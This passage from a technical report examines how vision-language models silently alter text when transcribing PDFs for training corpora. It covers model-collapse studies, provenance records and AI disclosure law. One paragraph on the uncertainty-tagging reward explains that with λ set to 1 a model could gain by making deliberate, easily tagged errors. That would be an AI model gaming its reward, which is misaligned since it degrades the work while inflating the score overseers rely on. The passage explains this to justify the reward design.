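By generation 100, only 1 percent of the accumulated data is real, yet the error is still less than two-thirds higher than at the start. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends this result to a broad class of statistical models, given standard assumptions and enough samples per generation. It also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast, even when data accumulates.

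Details can be lost even when the average error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with small models that generate pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The faces kept major differences such as gender and lost smaller ones such as glasses.

### Why a small synthetic share could still matter

The regression proof relies on the noise in each generation being random, so errors point in different directions and partly cancel. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, instead studied synthetic data with a consistent error. They found that when even 1 percent of the training data is of this kind, enlarging the training set can stop improving the model.

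In their setting, real examples follow a rule w and synthetic examples follow a slightly different rule, w + δ. If a share p of the examples is synthetic, a model with unlimited data settles on the weighted average, w + pδ. It is off by pδ however much data it receives. In the simplest case, the error is approximately:

E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples and c² measures the mismatch between the two rules. More data shrinks the first term but does not change p²c².

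With p at 1 percent and both σ² and c² set to 1, the floor is 0.0001. The ordinary error is larger than that until there are 10,000 examples for every input. So there is a plateau when p is 1 percent, but a model has to be very accurate to reach it.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that all the synthetic examples follow the same wrong rule, that the mismatch with real data doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, and that the model is either linear or a simplified neural network. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on mixtures of simple stories and another GPT-2's imitations of them. The imitations slowed the model's improvement but didn't produce the plateau that the team eventually expects.

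The mismatch can also consist of missing material. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analyzed scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data. If a model's output leaves out rare items, more of that output can't teach another model about them.

### Mixtures in pretraining

These theories concern long loops or unlimited data, but developers more often add synthetic text to human text once and train one model. The next table covers experiments of this kind from three papers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 1,000 models, each trained on up to 200 billion tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025) comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog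 posts and stories that the language model Mixtral wrote.

| Study | Model size | Synthetic share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 100 million to 3 billion | 33% rephrased web pages | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as with web text alone, at larger data budgets |
| Kang and colleagues | Same | 100% rephrased web pages | No faster than web text |
| Kang and colleagues | Same | 100% invented textbooks | Clearly worse than web text |
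| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 40% rephrased web pages | 63.7% average on 14 benchmarks, against 56.6% for web text alone |
| Zhu and colleagues | 124 million | From none to 100% Cosmopedia | Perplexity on 22 kinds of text rose from about 21 to 49 |

Rephrased text did best, which is encouraging for partly rewritten corpora because rephrasing changes far more words than transcription does. Kang and colleagues searched for the best share of rephrased text, and it settled near 30 percent. They also found that an 8-billion-parameter rephraser produced better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter rephraser did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

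Cleaning explains part of these gains. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages from Common Crawl, so the model that rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia also removed junk. DatologyAI rephrased pages it had selected for quality, but used a minimally curated web dataset as its baseline. A fairer baseline would have been the same pages without the rephrasing.

Kang and colleagues summarize their textbook results as showing the patterns that collapse theory predicts, but their curves are more mixed. A blend with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a blend with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind.

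Results for Cosmopedia differ between the studies. Zhu and colleagues found that average perplexity worsened as its share increased, from about 22 to 24 to 27 across three mixtures, so most of the damage came from removing human text entirely. In the DatologyAI experiments, replacing 40 percent of the web text with Cosmopedia raised the average benchmark score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 53.5 to 55.8 percent. Perplexity on human text rises when a model fails to predict unusual wording, which most benchmarks don't test. This can explain at most part of the disagreement, because Zhu and colleagues also report a decline on general benchmarks. Their models were also much smaller, and their human text was probably better to begin with.

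None of these experiments runs for more than one generation, and all of them report averages. Kang and colleagues also counted individual words and found that the synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl. A model can reach a lower average loss and still lose some of the words missing from the synthetic text.

### Editing single tokens

Zhu and colleagues also tested a setup closer to ingestion, in which a model changes individual tokens in human documents. Their method, ToEdit, uses Llama-3-8B to estimate the probability of each token given the text before it. If the probability is at least 99 percent, ToEdit resamples the token from the model's eight most likely tokens. It leaves all other tokens unchanged.

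A correcting transcriber does the opposite, since it leaves the expected words alone and replaces the unexpected ones. Zhu and colleagues tried that direction too, on biomedical text. These are the average scores on five tasks:

| Tokens that the model redraws | Average score |
|---|---|
| Probability of at least 99.9% | 38.5 |
| Probability of at least 99% | 38.7 |
| Probability of at most 10% | 35.7 |
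| Probability of at most 1% | 37.5 |

Redrawing unlikely tokens gave lower scores, as expected if unlikely words carry much of the information. However, the settings also differ greatly in how much text they change. A token with a probability of 99 percent nearly always comes back the same when redrawn, so ToEdit changes fewer than 3 tokens in 1,000 at ordinary sampling settings. About 35 percent of the tokens had a probability below 10 percent, and most of those would change. The test therefore compares nearly untouched documents with documents in which a model, without seeing a page, has replaced up to a third of the tokens, far more than a transcriber changes.

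The benefit of ToEdit is also uncertain. In the main experiment, it raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average biomedical score from 38.8 with unedited text to 40.9. But the score in the table for the same 99 percent threshold is 38.7, which is no better than with unedited text if the two setups match.

Zhu and colleagues give a proof that error stays bounded under repeated editing. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof assumes that the number of edits falls by a fixed proportion each generation, whereas the edit rate barely declined in one of Zhu and colleagues' tests. The objection matters because every edit adds noise, and unlimited edits would add unlimited noise. It matters less for a page that a model processes only once, because the number of edits is limited.

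### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three are based on a model's average error, and count as collapse either any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. Four are based on the model's output, which may lose variance, blur or drop whole categories, lose rare items, or gain items with no basis in the real data. The last is based on scaling, and applies when additional data helps less than it should.

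Researchers can disagree about whether the same graph shows model collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team that ran the experiment called the increase collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the leveling off as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that runaway error is unlikely under realistic conditions. In a simple model of the loop, the expected number of generations before only one possible output remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. They calculate that with a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But they also expect real data to disappear from the tails, where the rare cases are, and say it is unclear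 how much or how fast. Rylan Schaeffer helped write the accumulation paper, so this is one side's view of the dispute, but even that side expects the loss of rare cases, which matters most for names and unusual spellings.

### How transcription differs

Three features of ingestion make a full collapse unlikely. The most important is that a transcribing model works from a page, which gives it fresh evidence for nearly every word. The main exceptions are blank or unreadable pages. In the *Nature* experiment, the model had nothing to correct it when its text drifted from church towers to jackrabbits.

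Developers also usually ingest a page once per corpus, starting from the original file. If Ai2 transcribes its PDFs again with a newer version of olmOCR, the new model will work from the page images, not the old transcripts, so it can recover a word that the old version changed.

Finally, a model wrote 90 to 100 percent of the training text in the *Nature* experiment, while the general-purpose tools in the DAISY test changed only around one word in 10,000. For that share, the formula from *Strong Model Collapse* gives an error floor of c² divided by 100 million, far too low to notice in an average. The share may be higher where a second model edits the text, as in Qwen3's refinement step.

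However, an average is the wrong measure for a rare word. Marker replaced "denturist" with "dentist" in every run, so if every document that mentions denturists passed through it, the altered share for that word could be 100 percent, even if only a tiny share of the corpus was altered. A language model trained on the result would have an almost normal loss, but the word would be missing from its training data.

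Developers also can't tell from the collapse literature whether a particular dataset is safe. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies demonstrate collapse and describe its course but give no procedure for judging a corpus without labels.

### What could still close the loop

Developers train transcribers on other models' transcripts, as Ai2 did when it trained olmOCR on GPT-4o's. If someone trained a new tool on olmOCR's transcripts, and another on that tool's, each could repeat the earlier corrections and add its own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another. Whether a model collapses depends on whether it learns, directly or through other models, from models with no stable source of data. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that produced the data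 had a stable source. For transcribers, that source could be pages with known text, such as those Ai2 rebuilt for olmOCR 2. But even a model that doesn't collapse may make wrong corrections, and models trained on its transcripts will repeat them.

Republishing the output would remove the protection that the page offers. Suppose someone makes a new e-book from a transcript containing "dentist", and a crawler later collects the e-book. Its page now reads "dentist", so the next transcriber can copy the word perfectly, and anyone who checks the new transcript against that page will find no error. Placeholder Labs republished Ai2's transcripts as a dataset, which spreads the altered text without a page to check it against.

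Related models could make the same change in many corpora. RolmOCR and olmOCR 2 both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Alibaba used another version of Qwen2.5-VL for Qwen3's PDFs. If all three miscorrected the same surname, the original spelling would disappear from several supposedly independent corpora. Comparing the corpora would not reveal the mistake, and mixing them would not dilute it. Such errors resemble the consistent mismatch in *Strong Model Collapse* more than the random noise in the accumulation proof. How often related models make the same corrections is an open question, since further training may have changed how they transcribe.

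### Ten passes over a rare spelling

This illustrative example shows what repeated passes could do. A collection contains a rare spelling 1,000 times. A transcriber corrects it 5 percent of the time, and people republish each transcript as the source for the next pass. Nothing ever changes the common spelling back to the rare one. After n passes, the number left is:

1,000 × 0.95ⁿ

At a loss of 5 percent per pass, 950 of the original 1,000 are left after one pass, about 903 after two and about 599 after ten. olmOCR-2 restored 2.8 percent of the scrambled words in FaithC4, and at that rate ten passes would leave about 753.

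Fresh transcription from the original pages limits the loss. Suppose that half of the material in each pass comes from the original pages and half from the previous transcript. The number left then moves toward a stable level, x, that satisfies:

x = 0.95 × (½x + ½ × 1,000)

This gives about 905. As in the accumulation experiments, a continuing supply of original material stops the decline. If a page goes through only one pass, the spelling stays at 950.

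The example also keeps the correction rate fixed. In a loop that includes training, the rate could rise, because a spelling that becomes rarer in the training text also becomes less likely under the next model's language prior. Such a loop would be model collapse in the original sense, whereas the ten passes above involve no training. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. It studies text that one fixed model rewrites repeatedly, and notes that the variety of sentences can even increase.

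None of these experiments tests whether repeated transcription causes collapse. The multi-generation studies had models compose new text or images, the pretraining studies stopped after one round, and Ai2's comparison of olmOCR and Grobid text trained a single generation and reported benchmark averages. A direct test would start with pages whose exact text is known, including many rare names. Researchers would transcribe the pages, train a language model on the transcripts, build the next transcriber from that model, and print its output as new pages. They would run the experiment twice, once keeping the original pages in the training data and once without them, and count the surviving names after each round.

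## Recording and tracing what a model changed

Researchers have traced at least one extraction error from a scanned page to the output of language models. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has no meaning, but by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers printed in two columns in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* in the 1950s. Software that ignored the gap between the columns joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. This is an older kind of reading-order error, which VLMs make less often.

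A Russian chemist was the first to notice the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" and reported it under a pseudonym in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then searched for the phrase, found more papers, most with authors in Iran, and suggested a 1959 article as the origin. Snoswell and colleagues add a second origin in Farsi, where the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 use "vegetative" instead of "scanning" in English captions and abstracts, apparently because of a translation error.

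To find out which language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently wrote "vegetative electron microscopy". The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not, while GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still did. In one version of GPT-3.5, the phrase made up all 17 of the most likely completions. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the team named Common Crawl as the most likely source.

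That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. GPT-3 is also about a hundred times the size of GPT-2, so it could have memorized a rare phrase that a smaller model would have missed. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, the web held both the badly scanned papers and the badly translated ones. We can't tell from the completions which the model learned from, and OpenAI has not published the data.

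### Why a plausible error is harder to find

The phrase was traceable because it is almost never correct, so a search for it returns a short list of documents, nearly all of which contain the error or discuss it. The Problematic Paper Screener now includes it among the warning signs it checks for in 130 million articles a week. Retraction Watch reports that an editor at the publisher Elsevier first defended the phrase's use in a paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later corrected the paper.

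Marker changed "denturist" to "dentist". A search for "dentist" returns millions of pages, nearly all correct. If 50 of a million pages had originally said "denturist", someone would have to check an average of 20,000 pages against their sources to find each one.

The completion test wouldn't work either. If a model completes "her new dentures came from the" with "dentist", it may have learned from altered documents, or it may have learned that dentists are mentioned more often than denturists. Only a comparison with the original page can distinguish the two explanations, so it matters whether someone can still make that comparison for a given corpus.

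### What existing records contain

olmOCR's *Viewing results* documents the record that the tool writes for each PDF. Besides the transcript itself, the record has these fields, among others:

| Field | Content | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | Identifier for the document | a1b2c3d4e5f6... |
| `source` | Name of the tool | olmocr |
| `Source-File` | Location of the PDF | A path ending in document.pdf |
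| `olmocr-version` | Release of the software | 0.2.5 |
| `pdf-total-pages` | Length of the PDF | 12 |
| `total-fallback-pages` | Number of pages that pdftotext had to extract | 0 |
| `pdf_page_numbers` | Position of each page in the transcript | Page 1 is characters 0 to 1,234, and so on |

A reader who doubts a word can use the last field to find the right page of the PDF. Version 0.3.0 fixed the invented text on blank pages, so a developer could use the version number to search a corpus for documents made with 0.2.5 or earlier and transcribe them again.

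But the number identifies the software, not the model. Ai2's instructions describe a separate setting for choosing the model, so someone could run the newest software with an old model or one they had trained themselves. The record has no field for the model's name or the prompt.

The record also omits how each page was produced. In the older pipeline that olmOCR's documentation describes, the software could try a page up to eight times before falling back on pdftotext. The record counts the fallback pages without identifying them, and it doesn't count retries, so a page that succeeded on the eighth attempt looks the same as one that succeeded on the first. The "id" is a hash, a short code computed from the output text. It can be used to detect later edits to the transcript, but not differences between the transcript and the page.

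Besides the "extractor" field, FinePDFs records each document's web address, the positions where its pages end, whether Common Crawl cut the file off, and the file's location in Common Crawl's archive. If Common Crawl stored the whole file, that location is enough to recover the PDF and check any word against it.

The archive holds only part of each cut-off PDF, so the rest has to come from the original website. When Hugging Face tried to download 303 million of these files again, it got 162 million. The other 47 percent had already failed by 2025, and more links will have stopped working since. All of these files went to RolmOCR, so a VLM transcribed all the documents whose pages are hardest to recover.

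A record can also be wrong. The extractor labels in FinePDFs were swapped, and a maintainer noticed only while answering a question from yoliax. Copies from before the correction still have the labels swapped.

### What happens to the fields later

Ai2's Dolma 3 pool, the source of Olmo 3's main pretraining mix, keeps most of olmOCR's fields, including the software version, page ranges and fallback count. Ai2's dataset card on Hugging Face doesn't describe these fields, but it does explain that the names of the PDF folders begin with "olmocr_science_pdfs".

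A repackaged dataset can keep folder names but lose other metadata. In one such sample of long documents, each row has only the text, a token count and the name of the folder it came from. A reader can still tell that olmOCR was involved, but not which version, and can no longer trace a sentence to its page. Placeholder Labs lists document type, publication year, license evidence and source scores as the labels in its own collection. The collection's card identifies olmOCR as a source, so a user could look for the matching document in Ai2's pool.

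Any remaining record of what changed in a document doesn't carry over into the trained model, because developers usually join documents into one long stream of tokens and the model never receives the metadata. The record is useful only if it stays with the corpus and the corpus stays available.

These fields show that a VLM could have altered a document, and sometimes where to look, but none of them identifies a changed word. Several techniques could narrow down where the changes are.

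### Keeping the page or its hash

The most direct option is to keep an image of each page the model read. Ai2 did this for *olmOCR-mix-1025*, the set of GPT-4.1 transcripts it used to train olmOCR 2. It offers the PDF pages for download with the text, so anyone can check the transcripts against them.

Storing the original PDFs is difficult at the scale of a pretraining corpus. The 137 million usable PDFs that Hugging Face downloaded again took up 826 terabytes, or about 6 megabytes each, while all the text in FinePDFs takes up 3.65 terabytes. Copyright is another obstacle, because the right to publish a transcript's metadata doesn't include the right to republish the document. Placeholder Labs warns that the open license on the olmOCR rows covers Ai2's dataset but not necessarily every PDF in it.

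A hash of the page image is far smaller. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for the roughly 4.2 billion pages that RolmOCR transcribed would need about 134 gigabytes, less than 4 percent of the size of FinePDFs. At least one OCR dataset on Hugging Face already stores a SHA-256 hash of each input image. If someone later finds a copy of the PDF and renders the page in the same way, a matching hash proves that it is the page the model read. But nobody can rebuild a page from its hash, so if no copy of the page survives, the hash can't be used to check the text.

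Developers could combine the two by storing a hash for every page and images for a random sample. The sample could be small. If a transcriber changes one word in 10,000, as Marker did in the DAISY test, a sample of a million words, or about 2,900 pages at 350 words per page, would contain about 100 changes. That is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 percent, if the changes are independent. A small team could check those pages by hand in a few months to produce a measured error rate for the whole corpus, which neither Hugging Face nor Ai2 has published.

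### Comparing two extractors

A developer can also transcribe each page with two different tools and look for disagreements. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) builds on the observation that different models' correct readings tend to be similar, while their wrong readings tend to differ because the same text can be misread in many ways.

Tools with similar language priors don't make errors independently. If they did, two tools that each changed one word in 10,000 would both change the same word only once in 100 million words. But four tools in the DAISY test changed "theme" to "them", so comparing their outputs would have shown complete agreement on the wrong word.

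High benchmark scores are a poor guide to choosing the second tool. Gardella and colleagues point out that most benchmarks use clean, modern documents, so a higher score may partly reflect better guessing at what the text should be. Two high-scoring VLMs may both guess this way, so a tool that hardly uses context is a better check on a VLM. Tesseract, for example, restored none of the scrambled words in FaithC4, so its output would usually differ from that of a VLM that restored them.

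For PDFs made on a computer, the embedded text can serve as the other reading, and extracting it takes very little compute. The fastest parser in Hugging Face's timings could process all the pages sent to RolmOCR in about 5,000 hours on an ordinary server, roughly a forty-fifth of the time RolmOCR needed on an H100.

Most of the work in comparing texts is sorting out the differences. In the DAISY comparison of Gemini's output with the embedded text, Gemini had introduced only four of some 2,300 differences. A person checking them all would have examined about 580 differences for each one Gemini introduced.

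Software could shorten the list by keeping only pairs in which both readings are real words, such as "theme" and "them", and ignoring errors like "COvID". That would also leave out corrected misspellings, because "recieved" is not a real word, and names that aren't in the dictionary. A developer who cares more about facts than spelling might add every disagreement over a capitalized word or a number and accept the extra work.

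Scans are harder. On the Uruguayan microfilm, even the best traditional system misread 22 percent of the words on a typical page, so it would often disagree with the VLM, especially on the damaged passages where the VLM is most likely to guess.

### Marking uncertain passages

The model itself could mark where its transcription is uncertain. In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model (VLM) to transcribe a page as usual but put tags around any passage it might have got wrong.

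*Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, a Paper Notes summary of the research, describes how the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to mark its own typical mistakes. The model first transcribed damaged pages whose correct text was known. Software then found its errors and put tags around them, and the model trained on the tagged transcripts. The mistakes it learned to mark may not be in the places that look hardest to a person.

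Reinforcement learning followed. Apart from a penalty for outputs of the wrong length, the reward for a transcript was:

R = (1 − e) + λ × e × F

Here e is the error rate, F measures how well the tags match the errors, and λ is set to 0.9. If λ were 1, a model could gain by making obvious mistakes on purpose, because they are easy to tag and, with perfect tags, R is 1 whatever the error rate. With λ at 0.9 and perfect tags, R is 0.99 for a transcript with 10 percent errors and 0.98 for one with 20 percent. When the team tried λ = 1, the tags matched the errors better than before, but word accuracy fell from 84 to 77 percent.

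The next table gives results on Blur-OCR, the team's test of 2,048 page images. The tag score measures how well a model finds wrong words, using F1, which combines recall and precision.

| System | Tag score (F1) | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.21 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagging words by how spread out its probabilities were | 0.41 | 84% |
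| Ensemble of five models | 0.49 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.69 | 84% |

The trained model lost almost no accuracy and found errors better than the five-model ensemble did, using a fraction of the compute. General-purpose models could barely do the task, although newer ones may do better.

According to Paper Notes, the model tagged 62 percent of the words it got wrong. Together with the F1 score, this implies that about 77 percent of the tagged words were wrong. On a 350-word page at this accuracy, the model would get about 56 words wrong. It would tag 35 of them, leave 21 untagged, and also tag about 11 correct words.

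Those pages were in much worse condition than most PDFs. They were made from the text of free e-books from Project Gutenberg, with blur, noise and stains added by computer. The tags have not been tested on changes such as "theme" to "them" on a clear page, and they may miss such changes. The model learned to tag from pages where it made errors because the text was hard to read, but a model that corrects a legible typo may have high confidence in the correction.

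Saving the probability of each word would be simpler, since the model computes it anyway. Some tools already save something similar, such as Surya, whose newest version can output a confidence score for each block of text. But these numbers are only moderately informative. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) tested methods for deciding when a VLM should decline a question about text in an image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which RolmOCR and olmOCR 2 are built on, a cutoff based on average token probability led to the right decision about two-thirds of the time. Having the model rate its own confidence from 1 to 5 was less accurate on all four test sets.

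Small classifiers that read the model's internal states beat the best other method by an average of 7.6 percent. The most useful signals came from the middle layers, not the last one. This suggests that a VLM may carry information about its own misreadings that doesn't reach its output probabilities. The experiments used short answers to questions, so a corpus builder would need results on full pages before relying on the method.

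### AI-text detectors

Programs that classify text as human or AI-written don't require the original page or a second transcript, so they would be the easiest to apply to an existing corpus. However, for statistical reasons, they are nearly useless for detecting single changed words.

Suppose a detector gives each word a score. Human-written words average 0 and model-written words average 0.1, but individual scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1. The detector has to average over many words before the difference stands out. In a text of n words where a model chose a share f, the average rises by 0.1f, while chance moves it by about 1/√n. For the rise to be twice the chance variation, the text needs this many words:

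n = (20/f)²

The detector needs only 400 words if a model wrote everything (f = 1), but 100 million if the model changed one word in 500 (f = 0.002).

Even that figure is optimistic, because the average would have risen by only 0.0002, and any difference in subject or style between the corpus and the detector's reference text would shift it more. A positive result also wouldn't show which words had changed. Many detectors flag text that is unusually predictable, but a correcting transcriber replaces a single surprising word with an expected one, which looks like most of the words around it.

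A detector has much more model-written text to examine when a model invents a whole page. The RolmOCR passage about the "network of connections" has 156 words, all written by the model. But at Hugging Face's rate of 0.1 percent, only about 10 pages in 10,000 would be invented. A detector that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the real pages would flag about 109 pages. About 100 of those would be genuine, so deleting every flagged page wouldn't be worthwhile. A VLM could instead look at the 109 page images, as Hugging Face's did for transcripts beginning with "The", and this could also find invented pages that begin with other words.

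The age of the file would help to interpret a positive result. FinePDFs draws on web archives from 2013 onward. A page archived in 2015 was written before modern language models existed, so if it reads like the work of one, the transcriber is the likely source. For a file from 2024, the detector couldn't tell whether the style came from the transcriber or from an author who used a chatbot.

### Linking output to training text

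Another kind of tool starts from the trained model. OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's open models and finds long word-for-word matches in the training data. The search takes seconds because Ai2 indexes the data in advance, and it is possible only because the data is public.

With a tool like this for GPT-3, Snoswell and colleagues could have listed the training documents that contained "vegetative electron microscopy" and checked whether they were scans or translations. If the error were a plausible substitution, though, the tool would present the altered transcript as the source. For example, if a model answered that a dentist had testified at an inquiry, the altered transcript would also contain "dentist" and would seem to confirm the answer.

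A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document, but it gives the reader one document to check instead of a trillion tokens. If the document's record still has its file and page number, the reader can open the original page and find "denturist"; otherwise, the reader can check only the transcript.

### Documentation standards

Two formats could carry some of this information between organizations. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is a machine-readable description of a dataset. It can record each file's SHA-256 hash, and its responsible AI extension has fields for preprocessing steps and machine annotation tools. The Data Provenance Standards, from a business group, the Data & Trust Alliance, have a field for the method used to generate the data and another that points to the records of the datasets it came from.

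A developer could write "RolmOCR transcribed scanned pages" in either format, which would improve on the label "organic". But these fields describe a dataset as a whole, and so do the training data disclosures required by law. In FinePDFs, a VLM transcribed nearly a third of the documents, and a user can't learn which ones from a statement about the whole collection. Developers would need to record the details for each document or page, and the dataset's description could then explain those records.

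### A record for the ferry newsletter

The following record covers the invented ferry newsletter, in which the company wrote "recieved" and the training text has "received". The extracted page has three lines: the sentence about passengers, the table of months, and a model's description of the chart. The hashes are shortened, and each pair of numbers gives the start and end of a passage, counted in characters.

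```json
{
  "source_file_sha256": "9f2c...",
  "page": 3,
  "page_image_sha256": "41ab...",
  "steps": [
    {
      "operation": "transcription",
      "model": "olmOCR-2-7B-1025",
      "software": "olmocr 0.4.0",
      "prompt_sha256": "c07e...",
      "attempts": 1,
      "passages": [[0, 70]]
    },
    {
      "operation": "description",
      "model": "SmolVLM-256M",
      "prompt_sha256": "5d18...",
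      "passages": [[71, 133]]
    }
  ],
  "compared_with": "embedded PDF text",
  "differences": [
    {"passage": [10, 18], "used": "received", "other": "recieved"}
  ],
  "marked_uncertain": []
}
```

This record shows that a model wrote the last line, so a user who wants only the company's words can delete it. The entry under "differences" shows that the PDF's embedded text has the misspelling, so the correction probably came from olmOCR. Users can keep "received" or restore the original spelling, as a historian of spelling might. Anyone who doubts the embedded text can use the page number and the hashes to check the page in their own copy of the PDF.

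A cleaning model that edited the text afterward would add another step, and software could list its exact changes by comparing the text before and after. A company that combines this corpus with others would only need to keep one identifier per page, linking to the full record.

The record would still miss a change that appears in both readings. If the newsletter were a scan, and the program that produced its hidden text layer had also corrected "recieved", the list of differences would be empty. A developer would therefore still need to check a random sample of pages by hand and publish the error rate with the corpus.

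The extra data would be modest. The model, software and prompt are the same for millions of pages, so recording them takes almost no space after compression. At the DAISY test's rate of one disagreement in 30 words, a page of 350 words, or roughly 2,000 characters, would have about 12 entries under "differences", which would add several hundred characters.

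## Disclosure rules: the EU template and California's AB 2013

The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to publish a summary of each model's training data. Lawmakers wrote both laws mainly for copyright holders, consumers and people whose personal data is in the training set. Neither law mentions text that a model has transcribed, and no law requires a page-by-page record like the one for the ferry newsletter.

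### The EU form

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The requirement applies to large language models and does not exempt free and open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers must fill in, which covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

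The duty to publish a summary began on August 2, 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. That later deadline applies to Alibaba's Qwen3, which came out in April 2025.

Most of the form is a list of sources, with headings for public datasets, private datasets, crawled data, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The size ranges are very broad. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3's main pretraining mix has about 5.9 trillion tokens, so Ai2 would tick the middle box with or without olmOCR's transcripts.

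Section 2.5, on synthetic data, covers data made for "training the model directly on the outputs of another AI model". The main example is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The developer must name the models that produced the data. But the section excludes the use of AI models "to clean or enrich data", such as by adding "text descriptions of images".

Section 3 of the EU template, "Data processing aspects", requires developers to describe only how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining and how they removed illegal content. A third box, for other information about processing, is optional. Developers therefore don't have to disclose a transcription step, although the section's title suggests it would belong there. The European Commission explains that it wanted to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

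There is also a good reason to keep cleaned text out of the synthetic data section. If a developer could list a transcribed novel as synthetic, it might name the model that transcribed the novel and omit where the novel came from. A novelist looking for her book would still consider the transcript hers, even with a few words changed. The form is more useful to her than to someone who wants to know which words she wrote.

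### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office may check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether a model was trained on a particular work.

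The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that regulators asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. They also contacted developers that had not published the form. A company that ignores a request can expect another request, followed by a fine for not answering.

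So far, the Commission has pursued missing forms and copyright compliance. A developer that fills in every required box without mentioning a VLM gives the Commission no obvious reason to object.

### AB 2013's separate questions

California's *AB 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post documentation again before each new release or substantial modification. The law applies to individuals, companies of any size and government agencies that develop systems for public use.

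Two of the 12 points the summary must cover are relevant here. A developer must state whether it did any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the datasets, and for what purpose. It must also state whether it used synthetic data generation, which the law defines as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the seed data's statistical characteristics.

Because these points are separate, a developer that doesn't consider edited text synthetic still has to report the editing. The EU form has no equivalent requirement. But an answer as short as "We clean our datasets to improve quality" would arguably satisfy the California law, which doesn't require the developer to say that a model did the cleaning, or which one.

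AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own and leaves open whether and how the state would punish a vague answer.

### The ferry newsletter under both laws

This table considers a developer that trains on the ferry company's newsletter after a VLM has transcribed the page, a language model has edited the transcript, and another model has described the chart. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the template the "sole guidance" for EU summaries and doesn't discuss transcription by models. AB 2013 doesn't settle these cases either, so the table's answers are interpretations rather than official positions.

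| Step | EU form | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A VLM transcribes the page | Report where the newsletter came from; probably no need to mention the VLM | Report as processing; probably not synthetic |
| A language model edits the transcript | Probably excluded as cleaning, but the form sets no limit on the editing | Report as cleaning; could also count as synthetic |
| A model describes the chart | Almost certainly excluded as enrichment | Report as modification; probably not synthetic |

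In the EU template, the heading for a transcribed page depends on how the developer got the page. A copy from FinePDFs belongs under public datasets, and a PDF fetched by the developer's own crawler belongs under crawled data. A paper copy scanned by the developer belongs under "other sources", where the form lists digitized paper text as an example but doesn't mention OCR. The instructions also treat preprocessing as part of the original dataset. Both details suggest that the Commission regards a transcript as the source text in another format.

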